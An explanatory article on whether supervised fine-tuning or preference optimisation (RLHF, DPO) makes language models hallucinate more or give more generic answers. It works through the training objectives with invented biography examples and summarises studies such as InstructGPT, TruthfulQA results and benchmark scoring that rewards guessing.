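# Factual accuracy and generic responses in RLHF-tuned and supervised fine-tuned language models

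## The two kinds of training, and what counts as a false or a generic answer

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Pretraining, the initial training on a very large body of text, produces a model that can continue almost any passage, but a likely continuation is often a poor reply to a question. Developers turn this model into a chat assistant by training it further, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. In preference optimisation, it learns to give answers that people or an AI judge prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the classic form of preference optimisation, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a simpler alternative.

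Chat models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, and their answers can sound much alike. Researchers disagree about how much RLHF causes either fault and how much SFT has already caused it. Answering this requires comparing two models on the same prompts. The result depends on how the faults are defined, because "hallucination" and "generic" each cover several things that can change independently.

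### One prompt through the pipeline

A user asks a model, "Write a short biography of Marta Oelrich." Oelrich is invented, but suppose she was born in Riga in 1884, designed a footbridge in Cēsis, taught mathematics in Riga and died in 1951, and that the pretraining text mentions her only a few times. Biographies are a common test of accuracy because Wikipedia covers public figures well enough to check answers against, and few facts about a person's life are open to debate (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024, *FLAME*). Obscure people make the test harder. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the pretraining data, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

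Given the request, the pretrained model may produce a biography, but it may also produce a list of similar requests, because its training favoured likely text of any kind. SFT narrows this down. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the pipeline behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, which many later developers followed. Contractors wrote good answers, and the SFT data came to about 13,000 prompts. Training then minimised the cross-entropy loss, which for one prompt $x$ and one example answer $y$ of $T$ tokens is

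$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the next token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the example reads "born in Riga in 1884" and the model assigns "1884" a probability of 0.02, that token adds 3.9 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.1. Training adjusts the weights to make the example's tokens more likely. The loss is calculated the same way for the year as for any other token, whether or not the pretraining text contained any evidence for that year. Training on the answer "I don't know when she was born" would make that sentence more likely in the same way.

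SFT therefore copies good answers without stating what makes them good. RLHF, as Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, put the contrast, tries to infer the objective behind people's judgements and then optimises the model for it. The inference is the job of a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. To train it, developers sample several biographies of Oelrich from the SFT model and have people rank them. Ouyang and colleagues showed each labeller between four and nine answers to a prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. For each pair, with $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, the loss is

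$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests in which the chance that one side wins depends only on the difference between two scores. When the preferred biography scores 2 points higher than its rival, the predicted chance that it wins is 88% and the loss is 0.13. When it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training averages this over all pairs.

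Each label in this data records which biography the labeller preferred, but not why. The labeller may have checked the dates or liked the fuller account of Oelrich's career. Labellers also differ in their choices, and those who worked on InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Accuracy affects the reward only to the extent that it influenced the labellers' choices.

In the third step the model writes its own answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts the model towards answers that score well. The objective, to be maximised, is

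$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_\phi(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

with the average taken over prompts and over the answers that the model itself writes. The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is a charge for drifting from the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the price. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used $\beta = 0.05$. At that price, a biography that the new model is ten times as likely to write as the SFT model was costs 0.05 × log 10, or about 0.12 points of reward.

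The penalty guards against answers so unlike the SFT model's that the reward model's scores for them mean little, and against collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. Training still pushes the model towards high-scoring answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known exact solution to this objective, which multiplies each answer's probability under the SFT model by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If the SFT model is equally likely to write two biographies of Oelrich, and one scores 0.1 higher, then with $\beta = 0.05$ the exact solution makes the higher-scoring biography about seven times as likely as the other. Real training only approximates this solution, but the example shows how a small, consistent preference among judges can become a large difference in what a model writes.

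DPO reaches for the same solution without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around, so that a model's own probabilities express the reward, and put the result into the pairwise loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(y_w) - g_\theta(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$$

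The quantity $g_\theta(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much likelier an answer has become since SFT (the SFT model is the usual reference point, though developers can use another). The loss falls as $g_\theta$ rises for the preferred biography relative to the rejected one, and pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get more weight. Because only the gap between the two answers counts, the loss can fall even when both become less likely. If the preferred biography becomes half as likely as before and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the loss falls, and the freed probability goes to other biographies that no judge compared.

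### False statements and missing answers

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) divides hallucination into two kinds. In closed-domain hallucination, a user tells the model to use only a given text, and the model adds information that isn't in it. In open-domain hallucination, the model confidently gives false information about the world without drawing on any particular text. An invented detail in a summary of an article about Oelrich would be a closed-domain hallucination, while a false claim in response to the bare request for her biography would be an open-domain one.

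The difference affects what counts as an error. If the article leaves out Oelrich's death and the summary correctly gives the year as 1951, the summary contains a closed-domain hallucination. An open-domain answer with the same year contains no error. Closed-domain additions are also easier to catch because, as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out, a checker can compare the answer with the source text and filter out what does not match. Progress on one kind is therefore weak evidence of progress on the other. Ouyang and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean the closed-domain kind and test truthfulness about the world with a separate set of questions.

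*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination more narrowly, as inconsistency with the training data or the input, and reserves "factuality" for agreement with the world. By this definition, a model trained on text up to September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics, though by late 2024 that answer was out of date. The distinction helps explain where errors come from. It matters less when comparing an SFT model with the model trained from it, because both have the same pretraining text and are likely to get the same outdated facts wrong. That comparison can use the broader definition, in which a hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false or that the supplied source text does not support.

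Abstention is distinct from both false and generic answers. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines it as refusing to answer a query, and includes refusals on grounds of harm. The kind relevant to factual accuracy is an answer that admits a lack of knowledge, such as "I don't know when Oelrich was born." As Kalai and colleagues observe, a model that gave this reply to everything would make no false claims. It would also be useless, because it would provide no knowledge.

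A response can also abstain and answer at once, as in "I am not certain, but I believe she was born in 1884." Such a response doesn't fit well into a tally with only "answered" and "declined" as categories. These mixed responses can be common. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), an intervention on Qwen 3.5's internal activations led it to abstain in 88% of its outputs, but only 28% of outputs abstained without also giving an answer. The other 60% did both, and nearly all of these rejected the question's premise instead of hedging an answer.

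### Three meanings of "generic"

People call an answer generic when it makes few definite claims. They also call a model generic when it gives similar answers to different prompts, or much the same answer each time someone repeats a prompt. Readers can detect these two kinds of similarity only by comparing several answers.

The invented answers below show how the three differ. They are about Oelrich and a second invented person, Jonas Terrell (1902–1977), a botanist who spent forty years cataloguing the mosses of Wales.

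| What is generic | Oelrich, first sample | Oelrich, second sample | Terrell |
|---|---|---|---|
| The content is vague | Marta Oelrich worked in the first half of the twentieth century. | Building and teaching both had a place in her life. | Plants interested Jonas Terrell, and he wrote about them. |
| Answers to different prompts share a mould | Marta Oelrich (1884–1951) was an engineer best known for a footbridge in Cēsis. | Marta Oelrich (1884–1951) was a teacher best known for her mathematics lessons in Riga. | Jonas Terrell (1902–1977) was a botanist best known for a catalogue of Welsh mosses. |
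| Repeated samples for one prompt match | Riga, 1884: the birthplace and birth year of Marta Oelrich, who gave Cēsis a footbridge. | Riga, 1884: the birthplace and birth year of Marta Oelrich, who gave Cēsis a footbridge. | Forty years of mosses, and one catalogue to show for them: such was Jonas Terrell's career. |

No answer in the table is false, but a reader learns almost nothing from the vague row. Kalai and colleagues contrast two replies to a question about a date, "September 30" and "Sometime in autumn". The precise reply is more useful if it is right and is a hallucination if it is wrong, while the vague one is far less likely to be false. Vagueness also differs from abstention, because "Sometime in autumn" does not indicate that the day is missing. The survey *Know Your Limits* treats ignoring or reframing a question as a failure to follow instructions, not as abstention. A biography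 that skips a date the user asked for comes close to such a failure.

Similarity in form across prompts brings some similarity within a prompt, because a model that writes every biography in the same form will use that form again when someone repeats the Oelrich prompt. Its choice of facts can still vary, as the middle row shows. Similarity within a prompt does not imply similarity across prompts, since a model can repeat itself exactly about Oelrich and write quite differently about Terrell.

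Kirk and colleagues define the last two senses precisely. They had a model answer each of 500 prompts 16 times. To measure within-prompt diversity, which they call per-input diversity, they computed a diversity score on the 16 answers to each prompt and averaged the scores over the prompts. To measure across-prompt diversity, they computed the same score once on the set of first answers to all the prompts. Neither quantity measures vagueness, and the choice of score is a separate problem.

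Variety is not always good, either. When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A drop in within-prompt diversity on such a question might mean that the model now repeats the right date, or that it repeats a wrong one. The same drop on a story prompt is more clearly a loss. Answers to one prompt are also alike partly because they share a subject, and *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) raises this objection to *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). *Artificial Hivemind* reported repetition within single models and, as a separate finding, close resemblance between the answers of different models. Comparing one SFT model with its own successor provides evidence only about repetition within a model.

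### The checkpoint to compare with

A fair test of preference optimisation compares a model with the SFT checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, from which its preference training began. The two models then have the same size, pretraining and SFT examples. They should also answer the same prompts under the same sampling settings, because a higher sampling temperature makes answers more varied. Any systematic difference that remains comes from preference training. The SFT checkpoint is also the natural baseline because the KL penalty measures drift from it.

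Comparing an RLHF-tuned model with the pretrained model mixes the effects of both training stages. InstructGPT's often-cited drop in closed-domain hallucination has this problem because it is measured against GPT-3. Lin and colleagues separated the two stages by fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written examples and then running DPO from that checkpoint.

Outsiders often cannot compare a model before and after each training stage, because most releases, including Llama 3, come without intermediate checkpoints (*Beyond Surface Alignment*, 2026). Much of the evidence therefore comes from open families such as Olmo, which publish a checkpoint for each stage. Even in these families, an "SFT" checkpoint may not start from a base model. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, point out that the SFT checkpoint of Olmo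 3's Instruct line started from the SFT checkpoint of its Think line, which was trained on long reasoning traces. For the common benchmark in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained everything from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that had already gone through preference optimisation at Meta, so what they call the untrained model is a finished assistant. The recipe in *Olmo 3* (2025) also adds reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks after DPO, so its final model differs from its SFT checkpoint by two stages.

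Even with the right checkpoint, a before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of everything a preference stage changes, including the prompts, the answers and the loss. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) therefore calls its own comparison of public checkpoints observational. The effect of a stage can also depend on the stages before it. To separate the two, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models along five paths, with some stages left out and others in reversed order. A simpler control would be to continue SFT on the preferred answers alone. If that model changed as much as the DPO model did, the preferred answers themselves would explain the change, and contrasting them with rejected answers would have added little.

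There are three competing explanations for such differences. The first is that preference optimisation makes answers less accurate and more generic, because judges prefer long, confident and familiar-sounding replies and training concentrates the model's answers on what they prefer. The second is that SFT causes the problem by training a model to state facts it never learned, and that preference optimisation can correct this by ranking "I don't know" above a wrong guess. The third is that the accuracy and variety of answers depend much more on the data and the reward than on the choice between SFT, PPO and DPO.

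## The view that preference optimisation makes answers less accurate and more generic

The case against preference optimisation rests on measurements and a mathematical argument. Labellers found more invented information in the best-known early RLHF model after its preference stage than in a model trained with SFT alone. The mathematical argument is that the training objective could turn judges' slight preference for safe answers into a model that writes mostly safe answers.

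### Hallucination in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases on closed-domain tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A labeller marked whether or not each answer contained a hallucination. Because the baseline was GPT-3, the drop combines the effects of SFT and RLHF.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, gives hallucination rates from the same evaluation of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for SFT and 17.2% for InstructGPT. On these figures, SFT removed about four fifths of the hallucinations, and the model with RLHF had more than twice as many as the SFT model. The InstructGPT paper gives 21% rather than 17.2%, so the gap between SFT and InstructGPT is either 9 or 13 percentage points. Across all kinds of prompt, labellers still preferred the RLHF model's answers to those of the largest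 SFT model 73% of the time.

The labelling instructions suggest how both could happen. When labellers compared answers to train the reward model, they put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first. For example, if a summary of an article about Oelrich added a plausible sentence about her schooling, it might have won the training comparison for being fuller and then counted as a hallucination in the evaluation.

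This comparison has two limitations, however. The published rates pool models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, because only 11.8% of the test prompts were closed-domain, too few to separate the sizes. A pooled rise could therefore come mostly from one size. RLHF also began from a different SFT model than the one in the chart. Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT baseline in the chart for 16 passes over the example answers and chose the final version by its reward-model score. The SFT model from which they started PPO had two passes, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. If that model already hallucinated more than the baseline, part of the increase came before any preference training.

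Answer length may also have played a part. The example answers had a median length of 18 tokens for contractors' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. A model that imitates such short answers has few opportunities to invent details. Under a yes-or-no verdict, one invented detail also counts the same in a long summary as in a single sentence.

Unlike a plain PPO model, InstructGPT also kept training on pretraining text during reinforcement learning, a variant called PPO-ptx. This could have made it behave more like GPT-3. Reading comprehension tests offer a partial check. Their F1 scores measure word overlap with a reference answer, from 0 to 100. SQuADv2 includes questions that the passage does not answer, where the correct reply is "Not in background". Without examples in the prompt, the 175-billion-parameter SFT model scored 57.7 on SQuADv2, plain PPO 43.7 and PPO-ptx 59.9. On QuAC, a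 set of conversational questions about a paragraph, the scores were 45.2, 34.5 and 41.6, in the same order.

The pretraining text seems to have reversed losses on these tests, so it is less likely to have caused the hallucinations. The drop under plain PPO only partly supports the view that preference optimisation makes answers less accurate, because F1 also penalises correct answers for extra words and the two smaller models improved on SQuADv2 after PPO.

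### The same models on questions about the world

The direct objection to the hallucination result is that closed-domain tests are weak evidence about accuracy on open-domain facts. OpenAI's own chart supports this. InstructGPT's closed-domain hallucination rate was double that of the SFT model, but its score on TruthfulQA was also double, at 0.413 compared with 0.206. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack.

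Ouyang and colleagues also reported TruthfulQA results by model size. The table shows how often automatic judges rated an answer both true and informative when the models were given a standard question-and-answer prompt.

| Model size | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 26.7% | 52.4% | 28.5% |
| 6 billion | 25.3% | 57.4% | 46.4% |
| 175 billion | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |

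Checking whether true answers are also informative helps test the claim that preference optimisation makes answers more generic. The largest SFT model gave a true answer 51.5% of the time, but nearly half of those answers were uninformative. With plain PPO, almost every true answer was also informative, so the SFT model was more evasive than the PPO model on this test.

Two things weaken these numbers as evidence. When the researchers added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the largest InstructGPT model gave fewer true answers than the SFT model (61% against 85%), though more that were both true and informative (32% against 21%). The automatic scores also overstated the PPO models' gains, which Ouyang and colleagues credit two of the benchmark's creators with pointing out. Human raters found gains over GPT-3 that the researchers called "small but significant",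 and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than GPT-3.

GPT-4 also improved by different amounts on the two kinds of hallucination. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, it scored 29 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding closed-domain hallucination and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain hallucination. The two models differ in much more than preference training, so these figures don't isolate the effect of RLHF.

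### Hedging that judges rewarded

Some of InstructGPT's published mistakes look much like the generic answers that this view predicts. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. It then offered several possible outcomes, although the pumpkin would very probably explode. Ouyang and colleagues noticed such hedging on other simple questions and suspected that it arose partly because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, meaning a proper admission of uncertainty. Labellers may have rewarded hedging in general, and the reward model would then have learned to do the same.

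Another answer was both vague and false. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model wrote that there was no clear answer but that "some experts believe" the practice helps the brain leave its altered state. It added that no hard evidence supported these theories. The hedging makes the answer sound careful, but the answer never rejects the absurd premise and attributes a belief to experts who do not exist.

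The paper's examples use selected prompts and compare InstructGPT's replies with GPT-3's but not with the SFT model's, so they cannot show that RLHF increased hedging. They are useful for illustrating a suspected mechanism, in which labellers following a reasonable instruction come to prefer a certain kind of answer and training then reinforces that preference.

### How training enlarges a small preference

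The RLHF objective determines how strongly training acts on such a taste. For a single prompt, with $\pi(y)$ the probability that the model gives answer $y$, the exact solution to that objective is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, take the logarithm of this formula and solve it for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Putting this into the objective, which averages $r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)}$ over the model's answers, cancels the SFT probabilities and leaves

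$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the model. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Training on this objective therefore pulls the model towards one target distribution, $\pi^*$.

Suppose that the SFT model has only two answers to the request for Oelrich's biography. With probability 0.7 it writes the specific one, that she was born in Riga in 1884 and designed a footbridge in Cēsis. With probability 0.3 it writes that she worked in the first half of the twentieth century. The reward model gives the specific answer 0.5 and the safe, generic one 1.0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The weights before rescaling are

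$$0.7 \times e^{5} \approx 104 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.3 \times e^{10} \approx 6{,}608$$

The generic answer's share is 6,608 out of 6,712, or about 98%. In 16 samples, the SFT model would give the specific biography about 11 times, while the ideal RLHF model would have a 22% chance of giving it at least once.

These rewards can come from weak preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.5 means that judges prefer the generic biography 62% of the time. The generic biography becomes more common than the specific one once its reward is just 0.085 higher, which corresponds to winning 52% of comparisons. The formula does not include accuracy, so the same arithmetic applies if judges favour a confident biography with the wrong birth year. They may miss the error, or may like an answer for its length or familiar phrasing, and training will strengthen that preference too.

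A larger $\beta$ would restrain the effect, but Ouyang and colleagues found that human ratings of InstructGPT were best with $\beta$ at around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at 0 and at 2. They used 0.02. The effect depends on the ratio of reward to $\beta$, so values of $\beta$ from different projects are comparable only if their reward models use similar scales. The formula shows which way training pushes the model and how far it would go with unlimited time, but a real training run does not reach that point. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning covered about 31,000 prompts in 256,000 episodes, or roughly eight answers per prompt.

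Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that the penalty does prevent it, because every answer the reference model could give remains possible after training. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to the goal of maximising average reward. The penalty only opposes that pressure, and developers must tune carefully to balance the two. The example fits both descriptions, since the specific biography keeps a probability of 1.5%. But a user who asks once is very unlikely to see it, so the second description is more useful for understanding generic answers.

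The 2026 paper also proposes a different objective, which divides each outcome's reward by the model's probability of producing it. The adjusted reward for an answer then falls as the model gives that answer more often, and the ideal model gives answers in proportion to their original rewards. In the Oelrich example, it would give the generic biography 67% of the time and the specific one 33%.

### When the target itself has one peak

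In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found that the training objective itself can lead to mode collapse. A mode is a region of answers with high probability, and mode collapse is the loss of all but one or a few of them. Under common settings, the objective's optimal distribution is already concentrated, so an algorithm that optimises the objective perfectly will lose diversity. This is true for both forms of the KL divergence penalty. Researchers often attribute mode collapse to the "reverse" form used in RLHF, on the intuition that it settles on one mode while the "forward" form covers them all.

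The result has conditions, and the two settings that they name are weak regularisation, meaning a small $\beta$, and equal rewards from an automatic check. Both follow from the ratio between any two answers $a$ and $b$ in the target:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(b)} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

With a small $\beta$, any real difference in reward produces a huge ratio, as it did for the two biographies. When the rewards are equal, the exponential is one, and the ratio is the same as the SFT model's at every value of $\beta$. Suppose a mathematics problem has two correct solutions, and the SFT model writes one of them 60% of the time, the other 0.6% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Training with a checker that gives both solutions one point will remove the wrong answers, but the common solution will still be 100 times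 as likely as the rare one.

The equal-reward case supports the pessimistic view less strongly than the paper's title might suggest, because the imbalance between the two solutions was already present in the SFT model and preference training only failed to correct it. Equal rewards are also more typical of mathematics and programming than of conversation, since a reward model trained on human comparisons gives graded scores that are rarely exactly tied. For ordinary chat answers, the relevant condition is a small $\beta$ combined with a consistent difference in reward.

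GX-Chen and colleagues proposed rescaling the rewards so that the target distribution gives substantial probability to every high-reward region. In their experiments on large language models and on models that generate chemical structures, this improved diversity and performance with either direction of the KL penalty. Because the change is to the reward and not to the general method, the collapse in diversity comes from how developers usually set up the objective and is not inherent to preference optimisation.

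Changing the reward also reverses the biography example. If judges give the specific biography 1.0 and the generic one 0.5, the formula favours the specific one just as strongly.

| $\beta$ | Share of generic answers if judges favour the generic biography | Share of generic answers if judges favour the specific biography |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 0.3% |

The share before training was 30%. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the model ends up giving nearly the same answer every time in both columns, so within-prompt diversity falls whichever biography the judges prefer. The argument from the objective is therefore strong for repetition, but it predicts vague or inaccurate answers only if the judges prefer them. It predicts similar answers across different prompts only if judges reward the same features, such as a hedged opening, on many of those prompts.

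### Truthfulness at each training stage

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) tested four open models before fine-tuning, after SFT and after preference optimisation. The models were Llama-7B and three sizes of Pythia, a family built for research, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The training data were about 100,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic, in which people had judged which answer was more helpful or less harmful. SFT trained each model on the preferred answers alone. The researchers then ran PPO and DPO separately from each model's SFT checkpoint, which makes this a fairer test of the preference stage than InstructGPT's chart.

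The researchers measured truthfulness with multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions, each with four or five options. Accuracy fell by an average of 25% across all models and both algorithms. This figure is relative, like the others in the paper. For example, they describe a drop in errors on a moral judgement test from 56.8% to about 39% as a 31% improvement. A model that began with 30% of the TruthfulQA questions right would therefore end with 22.5%, about the same as random guessing.

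That 25% decline is measured from the model before SFT, and Li and colleagues found that SFT contributed most of it. The result therefore supports the claim that fine-tuning as a whole can harm truthfulness, but gives much less support to blaming preference optimisation. SFT here meant imitating the preferred answers, so the content of those answers seems to have mattered more than the later contrast with rejected ones. In a test of whether models agree with stereotypes, agreement rose from less than 40% to more than 80%, again mostly during SFT. The researchers suggest that the helpfulness data made the models more inclined to agree with whatever a user asserts.

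These results conflict with InstructGPT's scores on the same 817 questions, which rose between SFT and PPO. Model size does not explain the conflict, because the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT model also improved. The tests differ, since in one the model chooses an option and in the other it writes an answer. The judges' instructions also differ. InstructGPT's labellers had guidance on truthfulness, although helpfulness came first, whereas Li and colleagues describe public preference datasets as general-purpose collections that don't explicitly address such qualities. Training copies of one model on each kind of data and scoring them on both forms of the test would show which difference matters.

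Their toxicity results suggest that preference optimisation can reduce a fault that is more common in the rejected answers than in the preferred ones. Toxicity rose slightly after SFT and fell again after PPO or DPO, although the changes were small and probably within the margin of error. Of the preferred answers, 5.7% scored above 0.5 on an automatic toxicity scale, and SFT trained the models to imitate them. The figure for the rejected answers was 8.6%, so training on the contrast between the two pushed the models away from toxicity. By the same logic, preference optimisation should reduce false statements when the rejected answers contain more of them.

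## The view that supervised fine-tuning teaches guessing and preference optimisation can correct it

A competing view is that SFT teaches a model to guess and that preference optimisation can correct this. Experiments support much of this view, but the correction depends on judges who penalise false answers, and SFT alone can achieve some of it.

### Imitating someone who knows more

Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, described a problem with behaviour cloning, or training a model to reproduce a human demonstrator's actions. SFT is behaviour cloning applied to written answers. A contractor who writes that Oelrich was born in 1884 has a source for the date, but the model gets only the sentence. If the model has not learned the date, it can best imitate the contractor by picking a plausible year and stating it just as firmly.

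Let $h$ be the information that the demonstrator has and the model lacks. A perfect imitator then gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(h \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, h)$$

Sampling from this distribution is the same as drawing a value of $h$ with the probability the model assigns it, then answering as the demonstrator would if that value were true.

Suppose every biography in the SFT data gives a birth year, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 20 possible years. The loss on the year is log 20, or about 3.0. If the model wrote "birth year unknown" half the time, the probability of each year would halve and the loss would rise to 3.7. Training therefore pushes the model to give a year every time, although it will be right only 5% of the time.

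Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so the training signal can depend on what the model knows. Gao argued that an overconfident model will earn less reward, so training should favour a calibrated model, one whose confidence matches how often it is right. Gao also expected difficulties, because a model can exploit flaws in the reward and the KL penalty penalises a useful change in confidence as much as any other change.

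Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, developed the argument for chat models and credited its core to a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI. The argument covers questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge, not creative requests or questions about a supplied text. When the SFT data contain a fact that the model lacks, the model can memorise that answer, which Goldberg considered harmless, or it can learn to make up answers in general. Developers cannot leave such examples out, because they don't know which facts the model has. Made-up answers are usually wrong, so under reinforcement learning they score badly in the long run.

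A reader commented on the post that InstructGPT's SFT model had hallucinated less than its RLHF models. But those hallucination rates came from closed-domain tasks, which Goldberg's argument does not cover. InstructGPT's TruthfulQA scores mostly rose after RLHF, as we would expect if his argument is right.

SFT is not the only source of guessing, however. Kalai and colleagues proved that a pretrained model will make errors even if its training text contains none. They used the model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The model's own error rate then satisfies

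$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid statements and random errors, $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. For birthdays that never appeared in the training text, the classifier can do little better than chance. Its error rate is then close to one half, and the bound says that nearly all the dates the model gives will be wrong.

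Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small, which makes these errors hard to avoid at that stage. Later training can make $\delta$ large, for example by teaching the model to say "I don't know" far more often than ordinary text does. The case against SFT is therefore that it reinforces the model's existing guessing when it could reduce it.

### When a guess pays

Whether reinforcement learning discourages guessing depends on how it scores the alternatives. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$ points. If the model's best guess is right with probability $p$, its expected score is

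$$p - c(1 - p)$$

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

| Cost of a wrong answer, $c$ | Answer only if $p$ exceeds | Expected score of a guess with $p$ = 5% | Expected score of a guess with $p$ = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.90 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −2.80 | −0.60 |

With $c = 0$, a guess at Oelrich's birth year that has even a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues say most tests of language models work this way. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, an AI judge scores answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions could lead it to rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Developers who train and select models for high benchmark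 scores therefore encourage guessing, whichever training method they use.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold $t$ to each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake, which is the same rule solved for the penalty. A threshold of 0.75 requires a penalty of 3, although their paper gives 2, apparently by mistake. Stating the threshold would let one model do well at every level of caution, because the penalty for a mistake would no longer be unknown.

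Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested what happens when only the score for abstaining changes. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with PPO on trivia and multiple-choice questions, giving 2 points for a right answer and deducting 3 for a wrong one. One version also deducted 3 points for abstaining, and the other deducted nothing. If a right answer earns $a$, abstaining earns $b$ and a wrong answer loses $w$, answering gives a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability $p$ of being right satisfies $p > (b + w)/(a + w)$. This threshold is 0 in the first version and 0.6 in the second.

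As the questions became less familiar, the first model guessed at random more often and the second abstained more often. Both models learned from feedback on their own answers, so such feedback discourages guessing only if wrong answers score lower than abstentions.

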